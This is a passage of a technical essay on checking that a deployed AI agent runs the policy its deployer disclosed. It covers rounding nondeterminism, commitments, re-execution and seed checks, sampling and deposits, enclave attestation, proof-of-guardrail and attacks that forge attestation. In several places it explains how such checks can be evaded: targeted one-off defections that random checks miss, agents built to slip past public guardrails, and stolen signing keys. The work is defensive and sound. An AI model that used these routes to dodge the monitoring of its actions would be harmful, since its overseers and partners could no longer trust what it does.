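Most networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1.0.

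Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks, split long sums into parts and add the parts in an order that depends on the chip and the software. This order can change the result. *Hawkeye* (2026) separates this source of variation, which programmers can remove by enforcing one order, from differences in how chips do the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on one GPU gives identical bits every time. Answers from a shared server still vary because the server handles requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change the order of additions. An agent's move could therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server.

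The differences are tiny, but they matter when two options are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different hardware or batch setting, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. The team also ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most likely word. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in a 32-bit format.

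None of this affects the weight hash, because hashing reads the stored bytes and does no floating-point arithmetic. But when a partner compares results that two machines computed separately, an honest deployer with a different GPU can fail, which brings back the false rejections that comparing roots had eliminated. Converting the weights before hashing them can also affect the commitment, because Solberg's conversion program uses floating-point arithmetic and may occasionally produce a different root on other hardware. The safest course is to share and hash the converted weights, exactly as the agent will load them.

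One way to make the results themselves match is to commit to the machine as well. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical bits whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work between GPUs were the same, except for some models with weights compressed to integers. Another way is to fix the order of additions on every machine. Cooper and colleagues tried seven matrix multiplications on three types of GPU. All seven gave the same bits on all three types with their fixed-order routines, while none did with the chip maker's own library. Fixing the order usually slows the computation, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication throughput for an earlier set of fixed-order routines.

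Solberg defines the whole model in integers instead of floating point, so its results cannot vary. But the integer version of one large model gives the same most likely next word as the original only 86.3% of the time. It is a different policy, so a partner who inspected the original has not inspected the integer version. These trade-offs hardly arise for a network with 2,000 weights, which the deployer can run on an ordinary processor in a fixed order or design in integers from the start.

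Song accepts small differences and has the provider commit in advance to a limit on rounding error at each step. Such a tolerance lets honest deployers pass, but it also lets dishonest ones deviate within the limit.

### When the deployer will not show the policy

A deployer may have good reason to keep its policy secret, because the policy can reveal how much the deployer would concede, and a partner who has the full file can search it for weaknesses. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*, studied this problem for sellers and auctioneers and proposed a scheme that uses cryptography instead of a trusted intermediary. They recall that Goethe once used his lawyer as the intermediary, giving him a secret minimum price for a new poem so that his publisher would have to make an honest offer. The lawyer told the publisher the price, and the publisher could then bid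 exactly that.

The seller first publishes a commitment to a hidden mechanism (the rule that turns bids into outcomes) and a proof that the rule has certain properties. The buyers then bid. Finally, the seller announces the outcome and proves that the hidden rule produced it. Both proofs are zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing beyond the truth of what they prove.

In the simplest example, the rule is a single price, written in binary, and the seller commits to it one bit at a time. Everyone knows two randomly chosen numbers, *g* and *h*, and does all arithmetic modulo a large prime. To commit to a 0, the seller picks a secret exponent ρ and publishes *g*^ρ; to commit to a 1, it publishes *h*^ρ. With a toy prime of 23, *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, the published value might be 9. That could be a 0, since 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 9, or a 1, since 3² = 9. The buyer can't tell which, so the commitment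 is hiding. The seller could find both exponents with a prime this small and open the commitment either way. With a very large prime, it would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to do so, which much of internet security assumes is infeasible, so the commitment is binding.

If the buyer's bid reaches the price, the seller reveals the price and its exponents. Otherwise, the seller has to prove that the price is higher than the bid without revealing by how much. One binary number is larger than another if it has a 1 where the other has a 0 and all earlier digits match. The seller can turn this into claims of the form "I know the exponent for at least one of these values", and a standard procedure proves such claims without revealing which value it is. The seller can also prove the result of any calculation on hidden numbers by committing to its intermediate bits as well. For a random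 outcome, the seller commits to random bits, the buyer then names its own, and combining the two gives a draw that neither side controls.

Canetti and colleagues prove that such a protocol exists for any mechanism, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Whatever the seller does, the chance that its messages pass every check but the outcome breaks the rule it committed to is at most ε, which the designers can make as small as they like. Either binding or hiding can hold against unlimited computing power, but not both. A partner about to take a risk would want binding to have that protection, while a deployer guarding a trade secret would want it for hiding. An earlier version of the paper extends the idea to players who commit to hidden strategies, such as a secret reciprocity policy, in games with several moves.

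A deployer could prove to a partner that a policy reciprocates without showing the partner the policy itself. Suppose the policy looks at the last three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so the policy is a table of 64 probabilities of cooperating, and in 32 of those cases the partner cooperated in the latest round. The deployer could prove that each of those 32 entries is at least 0.9. In the running example, a partner who cooperates would then get 2.7, compared with 1 for one who defects, so the partner has good reason to cooperate without learning the exact probabilities. The deployer would also want to prove that the policy defects after the partner defects, because a partner who suspected that it cooperates with everyone would do better to defect and collect 5.

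This works because "the partner cooperated" is a precise statement about a small table. For a learned policy in a richer setting, someone has to define cooperation formally and find a proof that the network satisfies the definition on every possible input. Canetti and colleagues require the deployer to have such a proof, of reasonable length, and they exclude cases where people can only judge a rule by looking at it. For a large network, it is more realistic to offer test results. The partner chooses the test situations after the deployer has committed, and the deployer proves what the hidden network does in each. The partner learns roughly what it would learn by running the policy itself, and either way it would miss a hidden trigger that none of the tests contains.

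A commitment to a policy, whether disclosed or hidden, identifies the policy but doesn't show that it runs. The root would be just as valid if the deployer never loaded the file. This is why Canetti and colleagues need their second proof, which comes with the outcome. A partner who has the whole policy can more simply run it on the same inputs and check whether it makes the same move.

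## Checking actions by re-running the disclosed policy

Suppose the policy is a network with 2,000 weights that uses only integer arithmetic and makes no random choices. The partner has the file and knows every earlier move. After each round, the partner runs the network on those earlier moves and compares the result with the move the deployer sent. The same file and history always give the same move, so an honest deployer always passes this check, and the partner notices any move the policy would not have made.

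Besides a swapped program, this comparison detects when the deployer feeds its agent a false history or overrides its answer, if doing so changes the move. A different program that makes the same move would pass, but the partner loses nothing in that round. But the result comes too late to protect a partner who moves first, so re-running gives that partner a reason to cooperate only if the deployer will lose something over a mismatch, such as a deposit or future business.

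### When the partner cannot simply repeat the decision

| What the partner lacks | Why the comparison fails | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The partner has nothing to run. | Someone the deployer trusts re-runs the policy, or the deployer supplies another kind of proof. |
| The inputs | The agent may have acted on private information, such as its owner's budget. | The deployer keeps an encrypted record, which others open only in a dispute. |
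| The random draw | A policy that cooperates 90% of the time sometimes defects honestly. | Both sides fix the random seed in advance. |
| The same hardware | Rounding differences can tip a near tie. | The deployer commits to one type of machine, or the partner allows a tolerance. |

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that deals with the last three problems together. The operator runs a language model on a fixed type of GPU with a recorded seed, then publishes an encrypted record of the request and the answer. Anyone can challenge the result for a limited time. If someone does, a committee decrypts the record inside trusted execution environments, repeats the computation and votes on whether the bytes match. In 10,000 test runs on two machines with the same type of GPU, the results always matched. Results from two different types of GPU never matched, but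 the comparison included the model's internal scores, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the answers differed.

A deployer can record a false value for any input that only it saw, and the replay will still match the resulting move. Encrypting the record does not prevent this. The partner should therefore prefer policies that depend only on information that both sides have or that a third party has signed.

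### Replaying a random choice

If a policy cooperates 60% of the time and nobody fixed the random seed, the deployer can claim that any single defection happened by chance. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, point out that a language model provider can likewise claim to have drawn any word with a probability above zero.

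*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes this excuse by having the provider and the checker use the same seed. Many language-model programs choose at random by adding a seed-generated number to each option's score and picking the option with the highest total. For the 60% policy, the scores could be the logarithms of the two probabilities, −0.51 for cooperating and −0.92 for defecting. If the seed adds 0.30 to the first and 0.10 to the second, the totals are −0.21 and −0.82, so the agent has to cooperate. An agent that defects has chosen an option that scores 0.61 below the right one. Rounding error usually shifts the totals by much less than that, so it can explain a wrong choice only when the totals are nearly tied.

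In tests on three language models, more than 98% of tokens (the words and word pieces a model produces) matched exactly between provider and checker. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a compressed copy with 4 bits per weight instead of 16. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model still chooses the same token more than 95% of the time. The checker therefore judges a large batch of output as a whole.

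For a partner in a social dilemma, by contrast, a swapped policy matters only if it makes a wrong move, but a single wrong move can matter a great deal. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a fault that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's scores and picked at random from its top few options. On one model, averaging scores over a batch missed the mildest version of this fault, but giving more weight to rare, large gaps detected it. The partner should likewise check the largest gap rather than the average.

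### Comparing the numbers inside the network

A checker can also compare activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. This detects a different model sooner than comparing words does, because the activations differ even when the words agree. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens, which takes 258 bytes each time. The checker runs the model on the same text and rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. Two further limits apply to the remaining digits.

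Honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatches, while runs with a hidden instruction to always praise tacos produced at least 67. The researchers found no false acceptances or rejections in their tests, but say that slight changes to a prompt or to the weights are much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that using a compressed random mixture of the activations required less data for the same accuracy and let them detect the 4-bit copy from two tokens. Pal and colleagues compared the model's output scores instead. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 in total, while a single training step on one piece of text changed the scores by at least 471.

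These comparisons show that the right network processed the text, but not that the network generated it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write anything, run the correct model on it, and submit genuine activations. A deployer could likewise write a defection and then run the disclosed policy on it. Activation checks therefore also need either a seed check or a deterministic policy.

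### Re-running only after a challenge

When a policy takes a lot of computation to run, the two sides can accept each move provisionally and repeat the computation only if someone objects. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) gives the same job to several providers and guarantees the right answer if at least one is honest. If two providers disagree, a referee compares hashes of their intermediate results, finds the first operation where they diverge, and recomputes only that one. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

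In a two-party deal, the deployer and the partner can take the roles of the two providers. The partner has a reason to challenge a bad move, and the referee would also expose a false accusation. Arun and colleagues' method requires exactly matching results, so it fixes the order of arithmetic on every machine. This made running or training a 1-billion-parameter model take about 60% longer.

*TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) allows ordinary rounding differences instead. It measures how much each operation varies across four types of GPU and sets that operation's tolerance at three times the largest variation. In a dispute, the provider splits the computation into parts and the challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the tolerance. They repeat this until one operation is left, which took 11 to 13 rounds on models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations when splitting in two each time. A mathematical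 limit on rounding error or a small committee then settles the dispute.

The full procedure raised no disputes in 1,000 honest runs, which is consistent with an actual false-rejection rate of up to about 0.3%. The researchers also tried to force a different answer by altering intermediate numbers within the tolerances, and never succeeded. When the procedure used only the mathematical limits, up to 2.4% of these attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B worked.

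The perfect record against attacks is less reassuring for a choice between two moves. At the tightest setting, the attacks on Qwen3-8B narrowed the gap between the scores of the original and target answers by about 0.8 on average, and they failed because the original gaps were typically 18 or more. A policy that rates cooperation at 60% and defection at 40% has a gap of only 0.41. If it always takes the likelier move, a deployer with the same leeway could make it defect while staying within the tolerance. The partner should look for near ties like this during the inspection, or insist on exact re-execution.

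Disputes also require a checker who actually checks the provider's work. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) note in *VeriLLM* that when nearly all providers are honest, a paid checker can save effort by approving everything. They therefore require each checker to commit to its own intermediate results before seeing the provider's, then reveal a random selection.

### The one defection that random checks miss

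Checking a random sample takes less work than checking everything. If a fraction σ of decisions is false, *k* random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^*k*. If exactly one decision among *n* is false, checking *k* different ones catches it with probability *k*/*n*. With 100 decisions and 10 checks, that probability is 10%.

| False moves among 100 | Chance of catching at least one |
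|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 1 | 10% |

Checking ten rounds is almost certain to catch a deployer that cheats half the time, but it has only a 10% chance of catching one that follows the policy for 99 rounds and defects in the last. To catch that defection with 95% probability, the partner would have to check 95 of the 100 rounds.

Even these figures hold only if the deployer can't predict the checks. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, uses TOPLOC to check a sample of their outputs. The computers' operators don't know which outputs will be sampled, and they lose rewards or are penalized for invalid ones. The deployer also has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the partner will check. Otherwise, as *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026)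 warns, it could answer the checks with the genuine model and use a different one for everyone else.

Most of these methods aim to stop a provider from saving money on computation. Such a provider gains only a little from each false answer, so it has to cheat often, and checking a small sample will expose it. Yao and colleagues distinguish this "cheap cheating" from targeted cheating, which they leave out of their penalty calculation because it costs the provider more than the task pays. Pal and colleagues reason similarly about their method, in which a user hides three test tokens at random positions in an encrypted text. A provider that skips one position in a text of 100 ordinary tokens passes 97% of the time but saves almost nothing.

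A deployer in a social dilemma gains from the action itself, so a method that forces cheaters to do all the honest computation does not deter it. The deployer can run the genuine policy in every round and still replace one answer when the stakes are highest.

The partner can respond by choosing which moves to check. A one-shot game has only one move, so the partner should check it. In a longer game, it can check every move above a certain value and every defection that followed its own cooperation. If the policy is a 2,000-weight network, the partner can check every move, since each check takes a tiny fraction of a second.

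A checker that already has a language model's answer can process all its tokens at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. Wang and colleagues put checking at about 1% of the original computation, while Karvonen and colleagues estimate only a three- to fivefold speed-up. This saves time when an agent reasons at length before it moves, but not when it answers with a single word.

### How large the deposit has to be

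A deposit lets a check made after the move deter the deployer from making a swap. If a swap gains *g* and the partner catches it with probability *q*, the expected penalty covers the gain when the deposit is at least *g*/*q*. In the running example, a swap gains 2. If ten random checks in 100 rounds are the only protection against a last-round defection, *q* is 0.1 and the deposit must be at least 20, compared with 2 if detection were certain. Alves and colleagues use a slightly different formula, in which a cheat who is caught also loses the gain, so the minimum deposit is 18.

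False rejections raise the required deposit, because honest deployers then lose deposits too. Yao and colleagues calculate the deposit by dividing the gain by the difference between the detection rate and the false-rejection rate. With detection at 10% and false rejection at 1%, the deposit rises to about 22, and an honest deployer loses 0.22 on average. If false rejection were 9%, the deposit would be 200 and an honest deployer would lose 18 on average, far more than it could earn by cooperating.

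Some systems take only part of the deposit after each offence, partly to protect honest providers from a mistaken check. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that this weakens deterrence over time. Suppose the partner checks 10% of moves and a detected swap costs half the remaining deposit. With a deposit of 40, the expected penalty is 2, equal to the gain. The first detection reduces the deposit to 20 and the expected penalty to 1, so cheating is profitable from then on. If the relationship has a 95% chance of surviving each round, the paper's formula requires a deposit of at least 78 to make constant cheating unprofitable from the start.

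Shang and colleagues calculated that providers in three existing designs, including EigenAI, could raise their profits by between 1.5% and 8% in this way. Taking the whole deposit at the first offence removes this incentive, but then one false rejection costs an honest provider its whole deposit. This is another reason to prefer exact re-execution where the policy is small enough. The deposit must also stay locked until the partner has had time to check the last move. Otherwise, the deployer can defect on that move and withdraw the deposit.

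### Tests that look only at behaviour

A partner without the weights, the seed or the deployer's help can still compare an agent's answers with those of a trusted copy. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues, in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test that also identifies the likely substitute and estimates the share of requests it answers. According to the paper, a changed system prompt or sampling setting can look like a different model. Flagging such a change would be justified for a reciprocity policy, because the prompt and the sampling rule are part of what the deployer committed to.

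Such tests are best at detecting large, lasting differences. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier distinguished compressed copies of a 70-billion-parameter model from the original almost perfectly, but did about as well as guessing for an 8-billion-parameter model. Someone who is cheating can also adjust the model's output to pass a known test. Karvonen and colleagues defeated a test based on the average probability of the chosen words by changing how randomly the compressed model sampled, but their seed-based check still detected the compressed model.

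Suppose a disclosed policy answers cooperation with cooperation 90% of the time, but the deployer runs one that does so only 80% of the time. A partner that only counts moves needs roughly 70 to 80 rounds to detect the difference with 80% probability, if it accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest deployer. If the deployer instead runs the disclosed policy for 99 rounds and overrides it once, the partner will count about 11 defections when it expected 10, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. With an agreed seed, the partner could re-run the policy and identify each false defection individually.

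## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

Re-running a policy can reveal a swap only after the partner has taken its risk, and whoever re-runs it needs the weights. Trusted hardware can give the partner evidence before it takes that risk, without disclosing the policy. The deployer runs the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which should keep out even the deployer. The processor then signs a statement about which program is running there, a process called remote attestation.

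According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a TEE separates the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it. Here the deployer runs the chip and a maker such as Intel or AMD secures it, so the partner can rely on the maker instead of the deployer. Some TEEs protect a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. The TEE must then also keep out the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines on a server.

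### The attestation procedure

Suppose the deployer packs the 2,000-weight network, its interpreter and its libraries into one program, which the partner inspects. Attestation then goes as follows.

1. *The deployer loads the program into a TEE.* The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks access by the hypervisor and other outside software. This prevents the deployer from reading or editing the policy while it runs.
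2. *The hardware records the measurement*, which is a hash of what it loaded. A selfish network loaded under the same file name gives a different hash. Anything loaded later may escape the measurement. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, explain that Intel TDX has extra registers for software that starts after launch, while AMD SEV-SNP measures only the launch. On AMD, the weights must therefore be part of the launch, or the measured program must check them against the weight commitment.
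3. *The partner sends a fresh random number.* Without it, the deployer could run the genuine program once, save the report, and present it again after loading something else.
4. *The hardware signs a report.* The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions and a short field that the program fills in, which is 64 bytes long on TDX. The program uses this field for a hash of the partner's random number and of a public key it has just created. The deployer cannot write a report of its own because it does not have the hardware's signing key.
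5. *The partner checks the certificate chain.* On TDX, Intel issues a certificate for a key belonging to that particular machine, and that key vouches for the one that signs reports. This rules out an imitation TEE written in ordinary software.
6. *The partner checks the firmware status and settings.* It compares the firmware versions with the minimum in the maker's security notices, and rejects a TEE in debugging mode, which would let the operator look inside. This excludes genuine chips with known flaws.
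7. *The partner compares the measurement with the expected one*, which it computed by building the program itself. Otherwise the deployer could run any program it liked in a genuine, fully updated TEE. Most of the TEE programs that Wilde and colleagues examined would fail here, because an outsider had no way to find out the right value.
8. *The partner ties the report to the connection and to the agent's signing key.* It checks that the hash in the report matches the public key it received. From then on it accepts only moves signed with the matching private key, over a connection that ends inside the TEE. This prevents the deployer from forwarding a genuine agent's report while a different program sends the moves.

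These steps give the partner evidence, before it moves, that the inspected policy is loaded and running. They can also prevent the deployer from forging the history if the partner signs its own moves and the attested program checks the signatures. The deployer can still withhold the agent's answer or restart the agent from an older copy of its saved memory.

An honest deployer rarely fails this procedure, because the partner compares hashes rather than rounded numbers. The exception is the firmware check, which an honest deployer can fail if the maker has announced a flaw but has not yet released a fix for that chip.

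### Adding a GPU

A network with 2,000 weights can run on the processor, but a large language model usually needs GPUs, whose memory the processor's TEE does not cover. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's H100 can extend the protection to data and computation on the GPU.

The two kinds of attestation form a chain. The program in the processor's TEE requests a signed report from the GPU and checks NVIDIA's certificates and the GPU's firmware. It then sends the weights to the GPU over an encrypted channel. Intel's *Confidential Computing* describes one such channel, TDX Connect, which works with accelerators from any vendor. The GPU's report identifies the GPU and its firmware but not the model. The partner learns which model is running from the processor's report, because the measured program accepts only weights that match the commitment.

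The chain therefore depends on the processor. If the deployer can forge the processor's report, the program meant to check the GPU may never have run.

Forough and colleagues also warn that protecting the model does not automatically protect the rest of an agent. Memory stores and outside tools may lie beyond the attested area. For example, a reciprocity policy that looks up its partner's past moves in an outside database depends on whoever runs the database, unless the partner has signed those records.

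### Proof-of-guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied attestation to a similar problem. Developers often claim that their agent runs behind a guardrail, a filter that blocks unsafe answers or actions, but users of an online service cannot check this. The developer may also want to keep the agent secret.

Their solution is to attest only the public part. A wrapper program, whose code anyone can read, contains the guardrail and relays everything that goes into or out of the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper when it starts, and the developer's private agent is loaded afterwards as secret data. For each answer, the wrapper obtains a signed report containing its own measurement and a hash of the user's request and the answer. The user can then confirm that the answer went through the guardrail without learning anything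 about the agent.

The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages, and ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. They tried three kinds of tampering: changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 attempts), changing a random byte of the report (100) and changing the answer (100). Verification caught all 210 attempts. They also measured the delay with two guardrails, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and the fact-checking tool Loki.

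| Task | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Answering the prompts used to test it | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Answering the questions used to test it | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues put the average overhead at 34%. This figure is rough, since times varied between requests by more than the overhead. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small one that would be enough without a TEE, mainly because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. The difference is only 18 cents an hour, and a deployer who already rents a large machine would pay less extra.

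The paper insists that proof of a guardrail is not proof of safety, for several reasons:

- Guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was in fact safe.
- The guardrail's code is public, so a malicious developer can study it and build an agent that gets around it.
- A flaw in the wrapper might let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. The paper suggests accepting only prompts from the developer, and no executable code.
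- The user still has to trust Amazon, whose hypervisor measures the program and protects the keys. The agent also called its language model, GPT-5.1, through an outside service, which the TEE did not cover.

### Attesting a reciprocity rule around a private agent

A deployer willing to show its whole policy can have the TEE measure all of it. If the deployer wants to keep a bargaining strategy secret, it can copy the design of proof-of-guardrail. In the example where the partner moves first, the public wrapper would check the partner's signature on its move and answer "cooperate" whenever the partner had cooperated. The private agent would choose the answer only if the partner had defected.

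The partner then has to inspect and rebuild only the wrapper. Nobody has to prove anything about the network, because the wrapper enforces the rule whatever the network returns. The zero-knowledge scheme of Canetti and colleagues, by contrast, requires the deployer to prove that a hidden policy reciprocates, which is hard for a large network.

This works perfectly only where a program can recognise defection with certainty. In richer settings the wrapper would need a classifier, which would make mistakes, as guardrails do. Suppose it caught 54% of defections and turned each into cooperation, while the private agent always tried to defect. A partner who cooperated would average 1.62, still more than the 1 it would get by defecting. But Alice, who needed to be 80% sure before entrusting her savings to an assistant, should refuse. The deployer can also study the wrapper and choose the kinds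 of defection it misses, so the wrapper could catch a much smaller share of defections in use than in tests.

The report must also cover the input the agent was answering. In the chat version of their system, Jin and colleagues left the user's request out of the hash, so the report covered only the answer. That would be a serious gap for a reciprocity policy, because a signed "defect" means little unless the partner can see which history the agent was responding to.

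### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack that defeats the central guarantee of attestation, that a valid report comes from a genuine TEE. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they extracted signing keys from Intel machines whose firmware status was fully up to date. With those keys, they could sign valid reports for software running without any protection. They also extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

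The attack requires physical access to the machine and equipment that hobbyists can buy second-hand for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

Breaking the processor's attestation also undermines the GPU's. After breaking Intel's attestation, the researchers presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and it passed. They also examined BuilderNet, a service for the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars a month, and showed that a dishonest operator could profit by trading ahead of its users without being detected. A deployer who has swapped the inspected policy for another is in much the same position.

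Intel promised no fix in *TEE.fail* (2025), stating that the result does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future because, they report, Intel has indicated that no update can repair the processors already in use.

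### Fabricked

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, defeated AMD's SEV-SNP with software alone. They could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware, but not physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* (2026) reports a 100% success rate.

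The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and this time AMD took responsibility for fixing the problem. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published in April, lists updates for its main server processors dated between 26 November and 15 December 2025. It also gives the minimum firmware values a partner should look for in an attestation report. The fix for one line of embedded processors was not yet available when the notice came out, so an honest deployer using those processors would have failed a check that required the fix.

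On AMD chips, the signing key depends on the firmware version, so a machine with old firmware should not be able to sign as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips, derives its signing keys. As a result, a current version number in the report is no longer good evidence that the machine is secure.

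The Hacker News (2026) reports two later attacks on AMD servers, Mior and Skyfall, that also require control of the hypervisor. AMD lists firmware and microcode fixes dated 12 August, but planned to give server makers some of the necessary updates only in November and December. The same outlet reported in September that an attack called DDRop breaks both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. A partner therefore has to keep its list of acceptable firmware current, and an honest deployer may have to wait for a patch before anyone will deal with it.

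### Attested network connections

Another weakness, made public in 2026, lies in network protocols rather than in chips. Most internet connections use TLS, a protocol that begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Several systems send the attestation report during this handshake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) shows that a client can then accept a genuine report from one machine while connected to another. This breaks the guarantee in step 8 that the report and the connection belong to the same machine. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) notes that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection and that none prevented this.

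The attacker must be able to relay traffic and must have obtained a private key that the attested program uses for the connection, but doesn't need physical access. Researchers disagree about how hard it is to get that key. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that if the attested program is sound and its firmware is secure, the key can leak only through a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues reply, in effect, that keys can also be weak from the start, and point to a fault that made some AMD processors return poor random numbers while signalling success. Neither side estimates the cost of the attack.

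Software makers took months to respond. The researchers first reported the flaw in October 2025, and the first public security advisory, from Cocos AI, appeared in March 2026. Privasys moved two of its programs to a safer method in September. According to Sardar and colleagues' analysis that month, products from Edgeless Systems and Meta were still vulnerable.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. Van Lare, an executive at a company that sells TEE software, prefers to attest first, give a secret only to TEEs that pass, and use that secret to set up the connection. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a tool that attests where the session key came from and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. It requires no changes to existing applications.

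A deployer can always relay traffic, because every message to the agent passes through its network. If the agent signs each move with a key that never leaves the TEE, a deployer that diverts the connection can read the messages but cannot forge a move.

### When the attacker owns the machine

A hardware maker's decision to exclude physical attacks matters little to a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that such a company has a contract with the provider and can sue it. The exclusion matters when the people who run the program, manage the server and own the building distrust one another or compete.

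A deployer using its own server can open the case, attach whatever it likes and take as long as it needs. It also controls the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, as Fabricked requires. The partner cannot tell from an attestation report whether the machine is in a garage or a guarded data centre.

Official severity ratings are a poor guide here, because they reflect what the makers promise to protect. AMD rated Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, and the flaw in attested connections received 7.5. TEE.fail has no rating, although nobody can patch it and it is the attack that a deployer with its own server can most easily use.

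This also changes what the forgery probability means. A deployer with a stolen signing key knows that every report it submits will pass, so the threat of failing the check deters only deployers without a key. The partner therefore needs to estimate what share of deployers have a key and will use it, rather than the chance that a given forgery passes. In the running example, if everyone else is honest, cooperating after a pass is still the better choice unless more than two-thirds of deployers are forgers. Alice could tolerate only one in five. Whether a deployer would bother to steal a key depends on how much it would gain from the swap.

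### Neutral hosts

The most practical remedy is to put the machine somewhere that neither party controls. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party that both sides trust. They argue that a cloud provider caught tampering with its servers would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. Jin and colleagues' design already relies on Amazon in this way.

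The partner still needs evidence that the agent runs at the neutral host. Otherwise the deployer could attest from its own machine and claim that the machine belongs to the host. Several methods address this, most by checking a number that is unique to each processor and appears in the attestation report or the manufacturer's certificates.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Main limit |
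|---|---|---|---|
| Google's public registry | Google | Intel TDX | Covers only Google's machines |
| AMD's provider keys | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | AMD SEV-SNP | Meant for cloud providers only |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | No check on the host's software |
| Organisational certificates | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Rests on that organisation's physical security |
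| Data Center Execution Assurance | The host, through a separate security chip | Prototype on Intel TDX | Slower, and few hosts support it |

Google's registry is the simplest to use. Flashbots has added it to its verification software, which looks up the processor's number with a single web request. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the format for Intel's endorsements, in which an owner signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. Sakurai proposed the organisational certificates, which add about five milliseconds to verification. They also let a verifier reject a report signed with a key stolen from a chip elsewhere, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that chip.

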